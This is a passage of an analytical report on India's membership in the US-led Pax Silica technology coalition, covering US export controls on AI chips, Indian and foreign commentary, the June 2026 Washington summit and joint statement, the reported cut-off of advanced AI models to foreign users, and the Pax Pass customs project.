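In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that restrictions varied with the risk Washington saw in each country. Close allies in the first tier could buy fairly freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China were almost entirely shut out. India was in the middle tier, where buyers faced licences and limits.

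In India Seatrade News, Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, said the limit would have started at 100,000 units in 2025, then risen to 270,000 the next year and 320,000 the year after. These limits applied to a special licence for data-centre operators that passed security checks. Buyers without one would have shared a much smaller national allowance. Chandak worried most about start-ups and universities, which would have struggled most with the paperwork.

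The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reports. Washington never enforced the caps, so Raja Mohan's view that they held back model training in India seems too strong. The damage probably came from four months in which Indian companies could not be sure how many chips they could buy.

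Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the American AI stack created the American AI exports programme. Groups of American companies assemble packages for foreign customers, and federal agencies select packages to help finance and promote. The programme makes American hardware easier to buy but does not exempt it from export controls. India could benefit from the programme with or without Pax Silica.

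The old rule was not formally repealed. As of June 2026, the government still had not issued the replacement it had promised a year earlier, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That month the bureau confirmed that sellers still need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). This restriction therefore covers the Indian subsidiaries of Chinese companies but not companies headquartered in India.

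The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and is the rule now in force. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It also restored older requirements for countries in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, three of the bureau's risk categories. India is in none of these groups. The United States moved it into Group A:5, alongside allies such as Japan and Germany, in 2018. An Indian company with no Chinese parent can therefore generally import AI processors without an American licence.

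India has better access to American chips than Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates because of its older standing in American export law and because Washington does not currently regard it as a major route for smuggling chips to China. Pax Silica does not explain the difference, since the other three are also members and still need licences. Singapore, one of the founders, is on the new list of five, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in Group D:4.

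Singapore's government said it was studying the details of the new US rule on AI chip exports (Garekar, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Within days, Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Business Standard, *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*, 2026). According to Patrika, this is an opening for India, because companies that had planned data centres in south-east Asia may look for another site. Reliance, Adani and Tata would be well placed to offer one.

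They would have to choose their customers carefully, because the rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Operators that already provided this much computing power to such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

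India could still lose its present access. The commerce secretary can add any country to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security assistant, and the bureau has warned that it will consider downgrading countries that tolerate evasion. Adding India would hurt Indian-owned AI most. American-owned projects such as Google's hub could keep receiving chips without a licence if the companies met reporting requirements, while Reliance or Tata would have to apply for one. Indian companies that design advanced chips would also find it harder to show a foreign foundry that their products were not restricted AI processors.

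Membership might help India at that stage, because the State Department runs Pax Silica and could argue India's case. But the department's influence is limited, because other parts of the government produced the November rule. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. A record of keeping chips out of Chinese hands will probably help India more than its signature on the Declaration.

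## The argument over India's membership

Hardly anyone in the Indian debate denies that the country depends on Chinese magnets and American chips, but people disagree about how signing the Declaration affected those dependencies. Some of the harshest critics attribute rules to Pax Silica that the Declaration does not contain, which makes their case look weaker than it is.

### Supporters, with reservations

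Raja Mohan makes the simplest case for joining. He writes that no other partner offers India the scale of compute, the depth of research or the speed of private innovation that the United States does. He sees membership as serving India's existing ambition to spread AI through its whole economy, for which it needs raw materials and the American stack. He also thinks the need is mutual, because India's engineers, data and market make it "indispensable" to Washington. China is the only other country with comparable expertise, but Outlook India's *Will India Join The AI High Table With Pax Silica?* points out that India and China do not trust each other enough to cooperate on high technology.

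Krishnan, who signed for India, told a newspaper that what mattered was "access to the technology and being part of that value chain", as Ahmad (2026) reports in *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Coalition To Secure Semiconductor Supply Chains*. He did not expect any one country to dominate every part of the chain, and he wanted India to gain bargaining power by holding a big enough part that others could not ignore it.

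Pranay Kotasthane, deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, thought India would have earned money from the AI stack even without joining, through its chip designers and software firms. "Membership ensures it also captures influence", he said in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026). He hoped that Indian firms might get preferential access to compute, models and markets. But he was not very impressed with what Washington had produced so far, and called the American fact sheet "heavy on announcements and light on executable policy" in a fuller version of his answers, Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026).

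Bhandari also supports the signing, with reservations. He calls it a good start but advises Indians to "hold our applause" until someone works out the details. He thinks India has work to do before it can expect any gains, since it is weak in nearly all the hardware that Washington wants to export. He also expects India to hedge against "any crippling dependence on the United States", just as it hedges against China.

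### The Indian critics

On 23 March, Digvijaya Singh, a Congress member of the Rajya Sabha, asked in parliament whether India had taken "a step towards digital colonialism" by signing unconditionally, Asianet Newsable reported. He accepted that membership might bring investment and secure supplies, but he wanted the government to disclose the terms of India's participation and explain how the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 would protect Indians if foreign platforms processed their data. Three months earlier, his party colleague Jairam Ramesh had attacked the government because India was not a member, according to Daily Excelsior. Congress has thus criticised the government both when India was outside the group and after it joined, although a party can consistently want India to be a member and want to see the terms.

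In *Pax Silica*, a column for the Asian Age, the journalist Bharat Bhushan argues that the coalition's rules will now limit India's strategic autonomy. He fears that common standards will push Indian developers towards American cloud and chip companies and reduce India to a subcontractor that supplies talent and data. He also worries that other members could see weak points in India's power grid. Much of this rests on a misreading. Bhushan writes that the December signatories agreed to follow US standards and oversight, and he counts Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among them. None of those three signed in December, and the Declaration sets no standards and has no provision for monitoring power grids. He also asks what would happen to India's access if its relations with Washington worsened, a question that does not depend on these mistakes.

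An essay in The Wire is angrier. Its author compares the Trump administration to a "neo-colonial empire" and describes Pax Silica as a business venture for selling American AI. The author's best evidence is the State Department's "concierge service" for foreign buyers of AI chips, which Helberg said would turn diplomats into "business development officers for American AI". Bhandari sees much the same commercial purpose in the group but is not alarmed by it. The author also suspects that Washington wants India to get rare earths for the United States from rebel-held northern Myanmar, but concedes that this is speculation.

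India's communist parties were hostile to the wider relationship before the signing. In a statement published by Peoples Democracy, the Communist Party of India (Marxist) called the euphoria over the February trade deal "completely misplaced" because nobody had seen the details. The smaller Communist Party of India's *IMPERIALISM TODAY-STRUGGLE FORWARD*, which predates Pax Silica, welcomes BRICS but warns that "autonomy without socialism merely shifts dependency from one master to another".

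Other worries come from people who broadly favour joining. Ajey Lele (2026), writing for the defence think tank MP-IDSA two weeks before the ceremony, saw Pax Silica as an attractive way to rely less on Chinese minerals. He was more concerned about "arm-twisting by technologically advanced states in AI". Rami Niranjan Desai, in *India must remain strategically autonomous in the Pax Silica framework*, considers being "incorporated on unequal terms" a greater danger than being left out. She wants India to acquire skills and technology through the group while keeping other partners and its own rules, a policy she calls "networked strategic autonomy".

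People use "strategic autonomy" to mean different things, and NatStrat, an Indian research group, asked scholars and former policymakers whether the term accurately describes Indian foreign policy at all. Bhushan uses it to mean roughly equal distance from the great powers, which India would lose by joining almost any American group. Desai uses it to mean having enough partners and capability to refuse a bad demand, and membership could increase India's autonomy in that sense.

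### China's muted response

Ahmad wrote that China had "declared its opposition" to the coalition, citing a report in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper said the move was "essentially aimed at decoupling with China in the semiconductor supply chain" and would raise the cost of chips worldwide. The report is a useful clue to official thinking, but it was not a formal position of the Chinese government.

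*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks from February 15 to 23, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention Pax Silica, although reporters asked about US policy on Tibet, Ukraine and Iranian oil. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026) does not mention it either. When asked that day about Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States, Mao said that economic cooperation between countries "should not target any third party", and she would probably have said the same about India.

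Beijing had reasons to avoid a quarrel. Ten days before the signing, its executive vice foreign minister held talks in New Delhi with India's foreign secretary. *Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Indian Foreign Secretary* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the talks as "friendly, candid and in-depth". Chinese state media could also make an argument more flattering to China than a complaint about American plots. On 6 February the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) promoted an Indian newspaper commentary titled "Why India can't decouple from China", which said that India's manufacturing ambitions depend on Chinese companies. If Beijing believes this, it has little need to punish India for signing a non-binding text.

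### Doubts about delivery

Several analysts outside India doubt that India has much to gain or lose. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* approves of choosing members for their capabilities and covering the whole AI stack in one initiative. But it argues that Australia and India cannot meet the group's mineral needs alone, and that Pax Silica should set up a fund to build refineries in countries that have the ore. It also calls for easier movement of skilled workers among members, which would particularly interest India, a large supplier of engineers.

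The same analysis finds a gap in the National Champions Initiative that Kratsios announced in New Delhi. The Commerce Department's March guidance for its AI export programme did not mention the initiative. Non-American companies also appeared to be ineligible to join the groups that submit proposals, so an Indian company could buy an American package but apparently could not help assemble one.

Washington also hasn't settled how hostile Pax Silica should be to China. The Atlantic Council notes that some people in the administration and its circle of technology investors see China as a customer, others as a competitor, and others as an enemy. Helberg has said that Pax Silica "is really not about China, it is about America", according to ThePrint's *Joining Pax Silica is not all positives for India* (2026). In the month of the launch, the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip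 to approved Chinese customers. Partners must also consider whether the initiative will outlast Trump's term, and the Atlantic Council says they must see value in it "beyond the next three years".

Akhil Ramesh of the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, is sceptical about India itself. It is "just getting started and playing catch-up", he told Business Standard. He warned that if India mainly hosts data centres, it could attract a lot of investment but create few jobs, and would bear the environmental and energy burden.

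### Must India exclude Chinese suppliers?

An unsigned commentary carried by LexisNexis, written before India joined, describes membership as tying a country "exclusively" to a US-led bloc. The Global Times' charge of decoupling implies something similar. The Declaration does not require exclusivity. The signatories dropped the word "only" from the passage on trusted networks, and each government decides for itself whom to trust.

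India's behaviour since February also counts against the claim. Less than three weeks after signing the Declaration, India relaxed Press Note 3, a 2020 rule aimed mainly at China that requires investors from any country sharing a land border with India to get government approval. India Briefing's *India Revises FDI Rules for Investments for Land-Border Countries* (2026) reports a 60-day limit for decisions on investments in strategic manufacturing.

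The government also let some investors skip approval. Under Press Note 2 of 2026, a foreign company can invest without it if owners from countries bordering India hold no more than 10% and do not control the company. A fund in Mauritius that is 6% Chinese-owned, for example, no longer needs approval. *India sees Rs 4,896 crore FDI in 29 projects* (Ambey, 2026) puts investment under this exemption since May at 48.96 billion rupees, or about $510 million. The investors came from places including Mauritius, the United States, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, according to The New Indian Express' *10 per cent Chinese stake rule yields result* (2026).

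Even if Chinese owners held the full 10% of every investor, their share would be only about $51 million, so some headlines were misleading in describing this as Chinese money pouring into India. Direct investment from China and Hong Kong rose only marginally in 2025, according to India Briefing's *China and Hong Kong FDI in India* (2026). The sectors are more interesting than the sums because they include AI and data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *India Attracts ₹4,896 Crore FDI In 29 Projects*, and both are parts of the supply chain that Pax Silica is meant to secure. In October the government was considering simpler paperwork for the same investors, according to Dey's *Govt likely to further ease PN2 norms to attract investments* (2026).

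India still wants to keep control. China Money Network's *Chinese Investment Flowing into India Ahead of Xi Jinping's Potential Visit* (2026) describes a preference for ventures in which an Indian company is in charge and a Chinese one supplies expertise, such as the partnership between the phone maker Vivo and India's Dixon. Using Chinese know-how while limiting Chinese ownership fits the Declaration's mild wording quite well, but it is hard to reconcile with Helberg's speeches.

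A critic could fairly reply that a small shareholding in a fund is different from a contract to supply servers to a ministry. India's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, is a better guide to the second case. The first Trump administration pressed governments to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, but India said in December 2019 that Huawei could take part in its 5G trials. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought in the Galwan valley, on their disputed border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. When India approved 5G trials in May 2021, it left out Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. India never announced a ban, but from June 2021 telecoms operators needed official approval of any new supplier as a "trusted source".

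Bhandari draws on this history to predict that if India bars Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it will not do so "at the behest of Washington". The history supports his prediction, since American pressure had failed before the border clash. It also shows that India can exclude a supplier without a public decision, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether Pax Silica contributed to a future exclusion.

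Bhandari expects cheap Chinese AI hardware to tempt Indian firms, even where their government would prefer Indian equipment. For now, American export controls reduce the temptation, because Chinese manufacturers are short of chips and busy supplying customers at home. If a Chinese company with spare capacity made the lowest bid for a large Indian data centre, it would test the claim that Pax Silica members must exclude Chinese suppliers. That claim would be very hard to maintain if India accepted the bid and its standing in the group did not suffer.

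### Would India swap one dependence for another?

Desai warns that India could replace "China-centric vulnerabilities" with Western ones. The Pioneer's *The silicon shackle* calls Pax Silica a necessary exit from Eastern supply chains that could still mean "trading one form of vassalage for another". Desai describes a "subcontractor trap", in which India provides data, engineers and customers while Western companies keep the intellectual property and the advanced factories. India's chip designers already work largely on these terms.

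The critics' best evidence is how Washington has treated India over the past two years, including the Biden-era plan to limit its chip purchases, Trump's 50% tariff, and his order to keep monitoring its oil imports. Bhushan adds that Washington has treated its allies little better, citing American tariff threats against Japan and South Korea over chip exports to China. Ahmad, writing the day after the ceremony, also thought India should be careful because Trump had shown little regard for its interests.

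The Wire essay argues that members are more exposed because Pax Silica is not a treaty. India does lack a legal remedy if Washington stops selling it chips. But a treaty would also have bound India, probably on export controls and Chinese suppliers, and the critics who worry about autonomy would have liked that even less. The United States also withdraws from treaties, so a treaty would have protected India less than the essay suggests.

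Supporters reply, first, that India would have been dependent even if it had not signed. It bought Nvidia's chips before signing and would have kept buying them, because no other company sells it comparable chips in quantity. Kratsios made the point more generally in New Delhi, saying that "complete technological self-containment is unrealistic for any country" (Fortune, 2026). Second, Akbaruddin, whom Ahmad quotes, agrees with the critics that supply-chain coalitions "can become tools of power", but concludes that India should therefore be inside one.

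The other reply, from Raja Mohan and Kotasthane, is that the United States depends on India too. This is true, but the Indian government would have much less to threaten with in a sudden crisis. The US government could halt chip exports with a rule that takes effect within days. India could not withdraw its chip designers from American companies without putting its own engineers out of work, and the companies would have time to hire elsewhere. Mutual dependence does give American companies a strong reason to lobby for India in Washington.

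Both sides also wrongly credit Pax Silica with easing US limits on chips. Desai writes that it offers India relief from the Biden-era limits, but the Trump administration had abandoned them nine months before India signed. India's access to chips could therefore have improved without membership, which does not prevent that access from worsening.

On the separate issue of personal data, the critics Singh, Bhushan and Desai all want India's data-protection law to apply wherever a company processes Indians' data. Bhushan concedes that there is "no explicit evidence as yet" that Pax Silica overrides national law. Enforcing India's law is a real problem when an Indian hospital stores records with an American cloud company, but the problem existed before India signed the declaration in February.

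Bhandari's proposed remedy is an American assurance that technology India adopts "will not be arbitrarily withdrawn". India could ask for this in writing, much as the European Commission planned to seek confirmation of its own access. Even a written assurance would protect India only if Washington honoured it during a dispute. If chips keep arriving throughout the next serious quarrel over tariffs or oil, supporters will have good evidence that membership, or at least the wider relationship with Washington, offers some protection.

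### BRICS and Russia

India belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group. China and Russia are members of both. Outlook India says both groups challenge Western dominance and warns that joining Pax Silica has strategic drawbacks, though it thinks the government has judged that the economic gains outweigh them. Bhushan expects trouble in BRICS in particular, because others will see the signature as a "definite geopolitical choice". The United Arab Emirates, also a BRICS member, signed a month before India, so the Wire essay is wrong to call India the only BRICS country in Pax Silica.

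By late summer there was little sign of the predicted damage to relations with China. China Money Network reported in August that direct flights had resumed and that Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, was going to Beijing for talks with the Chinese foreign minister. India was preparing to host the BRICS summit in September, and Xi Jinping was expected to attend. Relations had been improving since 2024, and India's signature did not stop the improvement. China might have been friendlier if India had not signed, but nobody has pointed to a meeting or a contract that India lost by signing.

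The concern about Russia is more technical. India has its own list, known as SCOMET, of sensitive goods that need an export licence. Desai fears a "compliance trap" in which Indian companies, as they become part of an American-centred industry, could obey Indian law and still be punished under American law for selling to Russia or Iran.

US export controls do limit what Indian companies can sell to Russia, but Pax Silica did not create those limits. The controls apply to American technology anywhere in the world, so an Indian company that puts restricted Nvidia chips in a server and ships it to Moscow risks US penalties whether or not India has signed the Declaration. Membership would make a difference if Washington used it to press India to extend its own export controls to Russia, but the Declaration mentions only cooperation in enforcing each country's "respective policies". Bhushan claims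 that India has joined a bloc against "countries of concern" such as Russia, but the signatories removed that phrase from the text.

When the United States pushed India away from Russian oil, it used a tariff. If India changed SCOMET, its export control list, to target Russia, or repeatedly refused licences for exports there, that would be the first good evidence that Pax Silica was having a similar effect.

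Some critics worry more about India's reputation among developing countries than about Moscow. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* contrasts India with Brazil, which wants clearer obligations for large technology companies, and calls the signing a "major blow" to India's rhetoric on data sovereignty. CircleID describes the signing as part of a geopolitical realignment with consequences for the whole Global South. Raja Mohan instead sees India's actions that week as a sensible division of labour, in which it pursued diplomacy on global governance at the summit and built up its own capabilities with American help.

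In her earlier column for ThePrint, Desai reversed the argument, writing that India's credibility with developing countries keeps Pax Silica from "looking like an elite group". If she is right, India has something Washington wants that chip factories can't provide. But India would lose that credibility if other developing countries came to see it as a salesman for American AI.

### Shaping the rules or accepting them

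The LexisNexis commentary argues that a country that joins "after the table is set" has less leverage. Kotasthane thinks membership gives India a seat where governments are writing the rules of the AI age. Desai says India must secure such a seat, or it will become a "rule-follower".

India had no part in drafting the Declaration, but it lost little by this because the founders had already softened the passages that would have embarrassed it most. In June, Helberg also played down the idea that India was late, calling it "one of the first top 10 countries to join" in India Gazette's *Excited to partner India*. Yet that same week he said only that India "has the potential to be a comprehensive partner", according to IANS's *India Key Tech Partner* (2026). Gor had promised India full membership in January, so Helberg's wording suggests that signing had not settled how large a role India would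 have.

The founders' experience suggests that signing early brings fewer benefits than either side assumes. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before India joined, predicted a division between "allies", which would have priority in a crisis, and "clients", which could buy American technology on Washington's terms. That division has not matched the list of signatories. Singapore was a founder, but its buyers now need American licences for advanced chips, while Indian buyers generally do not. Access to AI chips depends mostly on American regulations, and Pax Silica members do not vote on them.

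India's late arrival would matter more if the group began to write common standards. The Atlantic Council recommends this and suggests that Pax Silica could become a "de facto global AI regulatory zone" in which a product approved for one member's market would be easier to sell in another. Indian software companies would then have a direct interest in the wording of, say, a security test for AI systems used by banks. Kotasthane's claim about influence would look much stronger if Indian officials helped draft such a test, or if Washington let Indian companies join the groups that assemble its export packages.

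## June 2026: the Washington summit and the 35-economy statement

Pax Silica's membership more than doubled in the four months after India joined. Sweden signed the Declaration in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May, bringing the total to 14 signatories. Another ten signed around the time of the second summit, which Helberg chaired in Washington on 25 and 26 June. These ten included the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan, which all produce minerals.

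The summit also produced the June joint statement, which reuses much of the bilateral AI addendum that India had signed with Washington in February. The statement extends that arrangement, in milder wording, to 35 economies.

### Twenty-four members and 35 signatures

News reports gave several totals for the group's membership. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, announced nine new signatories on the first day: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) listed the same nine but gave a total of 22, although adding them to the previous 14 makes 23. The lower count may have left out the United States.

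El Salvador also signed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the tenth newcomer, for a total of 24 signatories. Helberg gave the same figure in IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The EU is one of the 24, so the group had 23 member countries at the end of June.

Italy signed on 31 July, and ITIF counted 25 signatories in August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. That is correct with Italy included, except that Taiwan did not sign the Declaration but endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. More than 12 other countries took part in the summit as affiliates.

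The United States and 34 other economies signed the June joint statement, but some outlets mistook these 35 signatories for the members of Pax Silica. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) described all 35 as having joined the US-led initiative. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) also reported 35 members, but noted that Bahrain had signed the statement without being admitted to the group. Since the Declaration had only 24 signatories, at least 11 of the 35, including Bahrain, must have signed only the statement.

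### What changed from the February addendum

The June joint statement has the same structure as the addendum and almost the same title. Both open with the "physical backbone" of AI and then set out three priorities. Some passages are nearly identical, including the aim to champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment". The table compares the copies from Kerala Kaumudi and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

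| Subject | India-US addendum, February | Joint statement, June |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The two sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that favour innovation | The signatories "support the adoption" of such policies |
| Risk | "Paralysis of fear"; the "failure to lead" as a significant risk | No mention of either |
| Foundation for AI | "Free enterprise" | "Innovation, and fair competition" |
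| Heading on business | "Driving Free Enterprise" | "Mobilizing Private Industry" |
| Beneficiaries | Builders, coders, creators, startups and platforms | Builders, startups, workers, citizens, communities and platforms |
| Values | "Freedom, openness, and the rule of law" | "Entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law" |
| Hardware | Access to "compute and processors" | Access to "AI compute" |
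| Models | "AI models" | "Trusted AI models", both open and closed |
| Exports | No mention | Exploring ways to "jointly export our AI stack" |

Some of these changes are easy to explain. In February India and the United States said they wanted "our democracies" to remain the architects of the future. The June signatories included Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which are not democracies, so they kept the phrase about architects but applied it only to entrepreneurs. They also dropped the reference to working "under the Pax Silica framework", which would have made little sense for governments outside the group.

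The pledge on regulation would have been difficult for any government with stricter rules. Germany and the Netherlands, for example, have to apply the EU's AI Act. If they had pledged to adopt rules that advance innovation, American companies could have argued that the Act broke the promise. The wording "support the adoption" greatly reduces that risk. "Fair competition" is also easier for Europeans to accept than "free enterprise", because European regulators can use it against dominant American platforms. American trade officials can also use it against Chinese subsidies. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had signed the Declaration but did not mention the AI statement.

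The United States may have had its own reasons for removing the lines about fear. Tanner and colleagues report that on 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The same month, his administration blocked foreigners from using two new American models on security grounds. American officials would have found it awkward to ask 34 partners to denounce "the paralysis of fear" a few weeks later. It is unclear how much of the softening came from other governments' objections and how much from a change in American policy.

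Helberg still presented the statement in the spirit of the February summit, telling the Washington summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) similarly summarised the statement as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. However, the signatories did not reject strict regulation, and a government could support innovation while heavily regulating dangerous uses.

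The addendum was therefore a good template for the June statement's structure and vague promises of cooperation, but a poor one for its ideology. India signed both texts, and the June signatories did not say that theirs replaced the addendum, so India remains on record with a firmer pledge on regulation than countries that signed only in June.

India also got a little more from the new version. In the spring, Indian companies apparently could not join the groups that assemble American AI export packages. The June statement refers to "our AI stack" and to exporting it jointly, which India can at least cite when it asks for a share of that business. But the statement no longer mentions "processors", and access to processors suggests being able to buy the chips. A country can get access to compute just by renting time in an American company's data centre.

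The mention of open models matters for a similar reason. Developers publish open models for others to download and run on their own machines. Once an Indian hospital has a copy, neither the developer nor the US government can switch it off remotely. With a closed model, the hospital sends its requests to servers that someone else controls.

### India's question about cut-offs

India had a recent example of that danger when its delegation arrived in Washington. In early June, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic then shut off both models worldwide without warning, according to *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’* (Seth, 2026).

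Krishnan led the delegation. Jewish Insider lists his minister, Vaishnaw, among those present. Krishnan met Helberg on 24 June, the day before the summit, PTI reported in *MeitY Secretary Krishnan, US's Helberg discuss semiconductors, AI and supply chains* (2026). According to India Gazette's *US-India ties single-most consequential bilateral relationship*, Helberg said afterwards that the talks had covered TRUST and the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States.

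India wanted to build frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure, including services for healthcare and farming. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that Krishnan asked for protection against abrupt cut-offs. He told Seth that American officials had mentioned that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance."

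This is close to what Bhandari had recommended in February, but it is weaker than it sounds because Krishnan was describing a conversation and was not entirely sure how to classify what he had heard. Under the wording "once it is provided", Washington could still delay or refuse access to the next model. Krishnan said the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release. On 30 June, Indian government sources said the United States was still working through its approvals and wanted some restrictions before wide distribution, according to ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). An Indian ministry might therefore keep the model it already uses but wait months for a better one.

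The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that Helberg did not answer the newspaper's questions about Anthropic, but defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models. He said the aim was to prevent attacks on friends and partners. That is a reasonable concern, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But the partnership on AI opportunity that India joined in February did not spare Indian users from the shutdown in June.

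Helberg was warmer about chips and minerals. In a question session, he told IANS that India "has the potential to be a comprehensive partner" and that Pax Silica "opens the door" to more work on semiconductor manufacturing and mineral processing. He also mentioned India's young population and its software developers. IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) records that he declined to make the partnership about China. Asked about Indian concerns over Chinese supplies, he spoke of "over-concentration issues that are not unique to China". This wording was much closer to the Declaration's "excessive dependencies" than his New Delhi speech was, and easier for an Indian official to agree with in public.

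During the summit week, Indian officials also met companies at a roundtable on cooperation "from Minerals to Microchips". India's embassy hosted it with the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy organisation, and the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group. Krishnan told the meeting that chip fabrication in India was "now becoming a reality". The US Commerce and Energy departments sent officials responsible for innovation and critical minerals.

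K. Nagaraj Naidu of India's foreign ministry said the two countries were "moving from principles to projects", according to USISPF (2026). The organisers' statement lists no new project, investment or purchase contract, so his remark described an intention more than a result. Such meetings can lead to deals later, however, and Helberg said many Indian business representatives had come to the summit.

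### Pax Pass and the $50 million

The most concrete project announced at the summit was Pax Pass (formally the Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project), a system to speed AI-related cargo through customs. It will start in Panama. Helberg called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", and Pax Pass is the best example of this so far.

The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a call for bids, describes how it should work. A company sending a container of AI servers through Panama, for example, would submit the shipping and customs records, and an AI system would check them for anomalies, such as a weight that does not match the invoice. The company could then have the cargo X-rayed and photographed before it reached the port. AI models would compare the images with the declared goods to detect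 a wrong quantity or an unexpected density.

Companies whose goods passed could join a register of trusted shippers and use a customs "Fast Lane". A cryptographically signed log would record who had handled the cargo en route to the destination port, so that nobody could alter the record without detection. The department wants this to replace a rival's "insecure national transportation and logistics platform", almost certainly LOGINK, the Chinese state-backed system that many ports use to share cargo data.

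India does not take part yet. The department lists it among 21 priority countries and economies, but only Panama is in the first phase. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for bidders, officials will choose the other beneficiaries after the Panama phase succeeds. Indonesia, Turkey and Vietnam had not signed the Declaration but are also on the list, so India's signature gave it no obvious advantage here. Only American organisations can bid to build the system, but an Indian software company could work on it as a subcontractor with State Department approval.

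The Panama phase will probably do little for Indian importers, since AI chips made in Taiwan do not need to pass through Panama to reach India. A later version could help more. India's good access to American chips depends partly on Washington's belief that few of them leak to China, and a reliable record of shipments would support that belief. Bean also thinks real-time tracking could help enforce export controls.

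But a log that ends at the port would not show what happened to a chip afterwards. Middle East AI News reports that the Emirati company G42 has proposed a more intrusive system for Pax Silica countries, which would continuously verify where American chips are and who is using them. If India joined either system, it would have to decide how much commercial data to share, and Indian critics who worried about data sovereignty in the spring would have a specific scheme to examine. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises practical questions, including who can see the records and how a company could correct an error that kept it off the trusted list.

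The money is less certain than the announcement suggested. In June, Helberg said the United States was committing $50 million in foreign assistance. By August the State Department was saying that, "working with Congress", it "seeks to commit up to $50 million", as quoted in PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. The call for bids makes the sum subject to the "availability of funds". It covers both phases, so Panama and every later country would have to share it. (Bean writes of $50 billion, which must be a slip.)

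Applications closed on 20 August, and the department hoped to start work on 30 September. Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a recipient by 17 November, though it cautions that an award could exist outside the records it searched.

The $50 million would come out of the $250 million Pax Silica Fund that the State Department announced in March, which draws on money from the CHIPS Act. The department had only stated an intention to provide the $250 million, and doing so required work with Congress. It hopes to attract much more from private and state investors, and Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates. None is Indian, but India would gain more from receiving such investment than from providing it, for example in a rare earth refinery that private lenders consider too risky.

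### The Foundry School and the industrial zones

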